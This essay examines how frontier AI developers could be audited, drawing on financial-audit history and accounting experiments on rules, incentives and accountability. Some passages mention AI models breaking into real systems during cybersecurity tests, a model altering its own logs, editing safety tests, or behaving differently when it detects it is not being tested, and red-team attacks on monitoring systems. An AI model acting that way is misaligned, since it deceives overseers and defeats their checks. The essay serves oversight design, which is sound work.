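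Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous. But Anthropic could show the full evidence to another evaluator or a government institute without publishing it, and that reviewer could report whether METR's interpretation was fair. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should receive unredacted audit reports.

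Having to hand over evidence can improve that evidence before the evaluator finds anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

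Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An auditor would want to know how many incidents the search missed. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in 16, so this result is only modest evidence that the search missed few. Planting a few hundred fake incidents among the transcripts would test the search much better.

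### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company. An Andersen accounting specialist objected to some of Enron's methods, and the firm took the specialist off Enron matters after Enron complained. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors of listed companies from selling them many other services. It also makes the board's audit committee, not management, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

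An experiment provides good evidence that these arrangements matter. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Unlike pollution readings, many AI safety judgments have no right answer to check against, so a biased AI auditor would be harder to catch.

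METR takes no cash from Anthropic for its assessments, but Anthropic lets METR use its models for free. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR had only about 35 employees, that some of its funding can be traced to investors in Anthropic, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Some of the essay is speculation, particularly about the intentions behind METR's funding.

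METR's published criticisms suggest that it isn't captive to Anthropic, since a reviewer anxious to please the company would hardly have called its report far from adequate. But an evaluator may find it easier to criticise a company's reasoning than to conclude that a planned release is unsafe. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should help with staffing. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can still withdraw an evaluator's access, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

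Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. A levy on large developers, with a public body assigning the auditors, would most closely resemble the experiment in Gujarat.

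An independent auditor can still fail when a company sets out to deceive. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of directly asking a Singapore bank about money that Wirecard claimed to hold there. When banks in the Philippines answered questions about the money in 2020, they said the documents were false.

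An auditor who reads logs that the AI company has selected is in EY's position. The audit programme therefore takes logs directly from the systems that produced them and interviews people without their managers present. The model may also deceive the auditor. If the overnight model can alter its logs, even honest managers may pass on false evidence, so the auditor should prefer records from systems that the model cannot reach.

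### How much assurance is possible now?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit relies on the company's word. Auditors at the lower levels depend more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, while those at the higher levels take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

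The first level is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. The second is their near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on what companies say and consider risk more broadly. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now no auditor can guarantee that a frontier developer isn't hiding something important.

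Auditors can already examine the procedure behind a judgment. Ordinary company systems hold evidence of dates, approvals and replies to dissent, and accountants have long experience of checking this kind of evidence. For the overnight model, an auditor with direct access could give reasonable assurance that the developer wrote its record before the run and that an engineer approved every change to the safety tests.

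An outsider can examine part of the evidence for such a judgment. In early 2026, METR sent one person to attack some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems for three weeks, and it later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. An auditor could therefore test whether the overnight monitor catches planted sabotage, but could give only limited assurance about whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is not being tested.

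Whether the conclusion is reasonable remains mostly a matter of expert opinion. An auditor can reject a decision that no competent outsider would defend, such as giving an untested model every password in the company. In closer cases two good auditors may disagree, so a developer making a risky decision should ask for two opinions and publish both. Each auditor should explain their verdict, because readers would have been misled if METR had said only that it agreed with Anthropic.

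## Does a structured procedure improve judgments or only make them easier to defend?

An auditor can confirm that a developer consulted every source in the right order, but that doesn't show whether doing so changed the decision. A sceptic would say the procedure rarely changes decisions, because people who want a particular outcome can usually find an analogy that supports it, then use the record of the procedure to make their choice look well reasoned.

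Suppose the team in charge of the overnight model wants it to have internet access. The team could compare the model to an engineer on a night shift, who can use the internet, or to the automated systems that assemble software overnight and download the components they need. Both comparisons are partly reasonable. The team could pick one, reject a weak alternative, and list a few differences with a measure to compensate for each. Nothing in the record would be false. If the same team had wanted to refuse access, it could have used the laboratory analogy and produced an equally tidy record.

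Critics of the 2008 advisory committee on financial reporting, and some of its own members, feared that a structured procedure might only make judgments easier to defend. In drafts that the SEC (2008) published for comment, one subcommittee warned that companies could use a judgment framework as "a shield to protect unreasonable judgments". Another noted that companies may defend aggressive accounting, which makes their results look better than they should, by reasoning from an exception in a standard instead of its general principle. An AI developer would be reasoning this way if it cited an exception for vetted biologists to justify giving all its customers the same access.

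### Do people read rules to suit themselves?

Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996), in *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards*, asked experienced auditors whether they would let a client use an aggressive accounting method. Some auditors received a standard that supported the aggressive method if an amount could be "reasonably estimated", and others received one that supported it if the amount could not be.

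The auditors allowed the aggressive method when the client posed a moderate risk to them and required the conservative method when the risk was high. In both cases, they interpreted the phrase in whichever way justified their choice. The wording affected their explanations much more than their choices.

This is good evidence for the sceptic, but it also shows that auditors became more careful when they had more to lose. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) went further, concluding from psychological research that auditors could not be impartial under the American arrangements of the time. If they were right, telling an AI company's staff to be neutral will achieve little unless the company also changes who benefits from their conclusions.

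### Precise and vague standards

People can bend precise rules more than vague ones. In two experiments with chief financial officers, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, found that those who applied a less precise standard agreed with one another more and were less likely to report aggressively. A strong audit committee reduced aggressive reporting only among those who applied the more precise standard.

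The participants had to classify a lease. Under the rules of the time, a company recorded a "capital" lease on its balance sheet as an asset and a debt but kept an "operating" lease off it. Under a precise rule, a company can defend classifying a lease as operating if it falls just short of the limit, but under a vague rule it has to worry that a regulator will disagree. Agoglia and colleagues found evidence that this worry, along with concern for the economic substance of the lease, helped explain their result.

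Hunter, Rose and colleagues partly repeated the study in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*. They tested 135 people who prepare accounts, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh, with an average of 18 years' experience. Each played the controller of a fictitious company that would meet analysts' profit forecasts only if it kept a lease off its balance sheet. Half had a precise rule that made the lease a capital lease if it covered at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life. The others had the same rule with "the major part" in place of the percentage.

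The researchers also varied the executives' incentives. Some participants read that executives could sell their company shares at any time, and others read that executives had to hold them for at least five years. Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease). Under the vague rule, the average was 6.9 with short-term incentives and 5.1 with long-term ones, so participants were more willing to keep the debt off the balance sheet when executives had long-term incentives. Under the precise rule, the average was 0.8 higher with long-term incentives, a difference that could easily be chance.

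The vague rule therefore did better only when incentives were short-term. Hunter and colleagues think long-term incentives made participants worry less about scrutiny of the current year's profit and more about showing a long-term debt. AI companies that delay when staff can sell their shares, hoping to make them more careful, may not get that result. But the participants made a hypothetical decision about one lease, and the result was weaker when the researchers included only people who took "the major part" to mean 70 to 80 per cent.

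Hunter and colleagues describe an experiment by Peytcheva in which participants had to decide whether a picture showed a duck or a rabbit, with a financial incentive to choose the rabbit. Whether their instructions were precise or general made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people chose the rabbit with general instructions than with precise ones.

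Neither kind of rule removes the temptation to manage earnings. Accounting Today's *Earnings Management Just as Bad under IFRS as U.S. GAAP* describes a study that asked 616 financial officers in the United States, Europe and Asia whether they would recommend managing earnings in various situations. Overall, they recommended it about as much under American standards as under international ones. Officers in Europe and Asia who used the international standards favored accounting choices, while the Americans favored changes to the business itself, such as postponing spending. In the lease experiment, participants in every group also cut the research budget by about $1 million on average. An AI developer might similarly respond to strict release rules by using a risky model more widely inside the company.

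These results apply only partly to AI. The experiments compared two wordings of an existing rule, whereas an AI developer facing a gap in the rules has none to follow and so has more freedom. Financial officers also know that an auditor, a regulator or a court may question their choice. If that prospect restrained them, vague rules will restrain AI developers less until outsiders can question their decisions. Hunter and colleagues found no evidence that fear of regulators explained their results, but they found some evidence that concern for economic substance did, so part of the effect might carry over to AI.

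### Does weighing the alternatives help?

Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016) ran the most direct test of a judgment framework in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?* They gave managers and partners at the four largest accounting firms a framework based on the 2008 committee's advice to weigh the pros and cons of alternative accounting methods. The framework helped these auditors restrain aggressive reporting by their clients' management. This is evidence against the sceptic, because the framework affected what the auditors would accept and not just how they explained it.

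However, these auditors were reviewing someone else's choice. Their closest counterpart in an AI company is the internal safety group that reviews a research team's plan, and the team itself might benefit less. The framework also asked auditors to compare alternatives, not to consult sources in a fixed order. The experiment therefore supports including rejected alternatives in the decision record, but it provides no evidence for ranking similar rules above principles.

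Having to justify a decision can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse, according to the studies reviewed in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999). People tend to think more critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their answer. People who have already committed themselves to an opinion tend to look for arguments to defend it, and those who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards that view.

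Much of this research took place in laboratories. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, instead studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock told Julie Beck of *The Atlantic* that accountability almost always influences decisions, but "it's not always good".

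Timing and audience therefore matter a great deal for the overnight model. If the head of research has already announced a start date and will also review the record, the team knows which answer its reviewer wants and will probably defend it. The company could instead tell the team at the outset that it must explain its plan to one of five qualified reviewers, chosen at random after it submits the record.

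### Legal protection for reasonable judgments

If a good procedure improves decisions, the law could reward companies for following one. Some people have proposed an "audit judgment rule", under which courts and inspectors would not second-guess a judgment that an auditor made rigorously and in good faith. AI developers might ask for similar protection.

Kang, Trotman and Trotman (2015), in *The effect of an Audit Judgment Rule*, tested how the rule might affect members of audit committees, who are supposed to question the auditors. With the rule in place, members felt more accountable for ensuring that the accounts were reasonable. On average, though, they did not ask more questions or more probing ones.

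The rule had a worse effect on auditors themselves. Kang, Piercey and Trotman, in *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors’ Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?*, found that it made auditors less likely to choose innovative procedures, especially when the risk was high. Auditors avoided these procedures even though they thought them more effective, perhaps because a traditional method is easier to defend as rigorous. The same reaction would be harmful in AI safety, where a developer may need a test that nobody has used before. A law that protected rigorous judgments could lead developers to repeat familiar tests that their models have learned to recognise.

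Without such protection, juries may have to decide whether a judgment was reasonable, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how juries treat vague standards. Kadous and Mercer (2012), in *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, presented a case to 749 mock jurors and varied the precision of the accounting standard. The effect of precision on verdicts depended on how aggressive the company's accounts were and on what was normal in its industry.

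In a later experiment, *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* (2016), Kadous and Mercer found that a vague standard led to more second-guessing of auditors when the accounts were conservative but less when they were aggressive. If juries treated AI developers the same way, the lack of a clear standard would lead them to second-guess careful companies more and reckless ones less. In *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, Sennetti found that people serving as jurors at a county court judged auditors more harshly if the auditors had relied on a general principle, and that hindsight influenced their judgment.

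The size of the loss may matter too. An earlier experiment, *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations* (Kadous, 2000), found that the consequences of a failed audit can affect the standard of care jurors expect. Sennetti found no such effect. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good record will protect it after a disaster, which limits how far fear of lawsuits will encourage good procedure.

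Appeals to common practice can also make a judgment more persuasive without making it better. In an experiment with 191 managers, those judging an audit under vague standards thought more highly of it when the auditor cited industry norms to justify a proposed change (Boyle, 2024, *How do auditors' use of industry norms differentially impact management evaluations*). Reviewers should keep this effect in mind when they read that "all leading developers do this."

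### Which parts of the procedure have evidence behind them?

Some design choices have experimental support, while others are only plausible.

| Design choice | Main support | Weakness of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the pros and cons of real alternatives | Backof and colleagues | The participants were reviewing someone else's choice |
| Tell the team before it starts that it must answer to a reviewer whose views it doesn't know | Lerner and Tetlock | Much of the research took place in laboratories |
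| Choose reviewers who gain nothing from going ahead | Hackenbrack and Nelson; Brown | Both showed the effect of pressure, but not that independent reviewers remove it |
| Give the board committee precise conditions to enforce | Agoglia and colleagues | It was one pair of experiments, on financial reporting |
| Fix the criteria before seeing the results | Plausibility | Hackenbrack and Nelson showed that people bend open wording, but did not test this remedy |
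| Assign someone to argue the other side | Plausibility | The critic may only go through the motions |
| Lock the record when the decision takes effect | Plausibility | This prevents later changes but may not improve the decision |

The result for board committees has another possible explanation. Financial officers with a vague standard were already reporting less aggressively, so a strong committee may have had less to correct. Precise conditions are still useful, because directors can easily enforce "stop if the model changes a safety test" but not "stop if the model behaves worryingly".

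Fixing criteria in advance should make results harder to reinterpret. Suppose a team decides before a test that its monitor must catch at least 48 of 50 planted flaws, and it catches 46. The team can still argue that 46 is enough, but only by openly changing its own standard. If it had promised only that the monitor would be "effective", it could have called 46 a success.

The person who argues the other side should choose the rival analogy, so that the team cannot pick a weak one. If the team is deciding whether to give a model internet access, the critic might choose the analogy of a laboratory and ask why a model that looks for ways around obstacles should have an open connection. The company could judge critics by the flaws they find, since a critic who loses nothing when an objection fails may not raise a serious one.

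### Would bright lines work better?

A bright line is an exact limit that leaves little to judgment. It is easy to check, makes companies easier to compare and can prevent some aggressive choices. The SEC's advisory subcommittee on complexity acknowledged these advantages in 2008 but recommended using fewer bright lines, partly because of experience with lease accounting.

The old American rule required a company to put a lease on its balance sheet if it covered at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life or the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of the asset's value, among other tests. A seven-and-a-half-year lease on a machine that lasts ten years had to go on the balance sheet, but a lease one month shorter could stay off if it met none of the other tests. According to the SEC draft, whole industries grew up around structuring leases to avoid the rule. Hunter and colleagues cite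 a study by Imhoff and Thomas, who found that after the rule came in, companies that had relied heavily on capital leases reported fewer of them and more operating leases.

AI developers could do the same. If a rule required extra monitoring for sessions longer than eight hours, a developer could restart the model after seven hours and 59 minutes. Even a rule that the model must never edit safety tests would fail if the team moved some test code into a folder the rule didn't mention.

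The subcommittee preferred proportionate accounting. In its example, a company leases a $100 machine for four years of its ten-year life. The company records about $35 for the right to use the machine, rather than $100 or nothing. An AI developer could likewise require more review as a model works longer and receives more permissions, so that staying just below a limit would bring little benefit.

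Where a proportionate rule would not work, the subcommittee suggested a presumption, which is a conclusion that holds unless other facts outweigh it. The default of not going ahead, which already covers the overnight model's internet access, is a presumption of this kind.

Fixed rules seem best for a few steps that could cause severe or irreversible harm and that an outsider can easily check. Each rule should state its purpose, so that a reviewer can object when a team follows the wording but defeats that purpose. Judgment is better for questions such as which changes need a second reader, where an exact limit would often be wrong.

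### What would settle the question for AI?

The participants in these experiments were accountants, auditors, managers, jurors and advertising staff, not AI developers. Decisions such as those on Astra and Claude Opus 4 can't show whether a structured procedure improves developers' judgments, because nobody knows what OpenAI or Anthropic would have decided under a different procedure. Waiting for accidents would not help much either, because severe ones are rare and a reckless decision can turn out well.

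A better test would use invented cases with known answers. Researchers could write plans for using a model, hide a serious flaw in some of the safeguards, and give the plans to people who make such decisions. Half would use the full procedure and half would decide as they normally do. If the procedure raised the share who rejected a flawed plan from 50 to 70 per cent, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few people make such decisions, so several companies would have to take part. Some participants should also have a reason to want approval, such as a bonus for finishing early, because the sceptic's argument concerns people who want a particular answer.

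The researchers would also have to test whether the records mislead reviewers. Suppose that out of 100 plans, 40 are unsafe:

| | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans the teams approve | 20 | 15 |
| Of these, plans the outside reviewers catch | 10 | 3 |
| Unsafe plans that go ahead | 10 | 12 |

In this invented example, the procedure improves the teams' judgments but also makes their records more convincing, so reviewers approve a larger share of the unsafe plans that remain. As a result, more unsafe plans go ahead overall. An experiment that measured only the teams' decisions would miss this increase.

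A developer could start on a smaller scale by randomly assigning some of its routine internal decisions to the full procedure. A separate team could then attack the safeguards from decisions made with and without it and count the failures. The developer could also give reviewers the evidence for some decisions without the written justification. If reviewers caught more flaws that way, they should record their own view of the evidence before seeing the justification.
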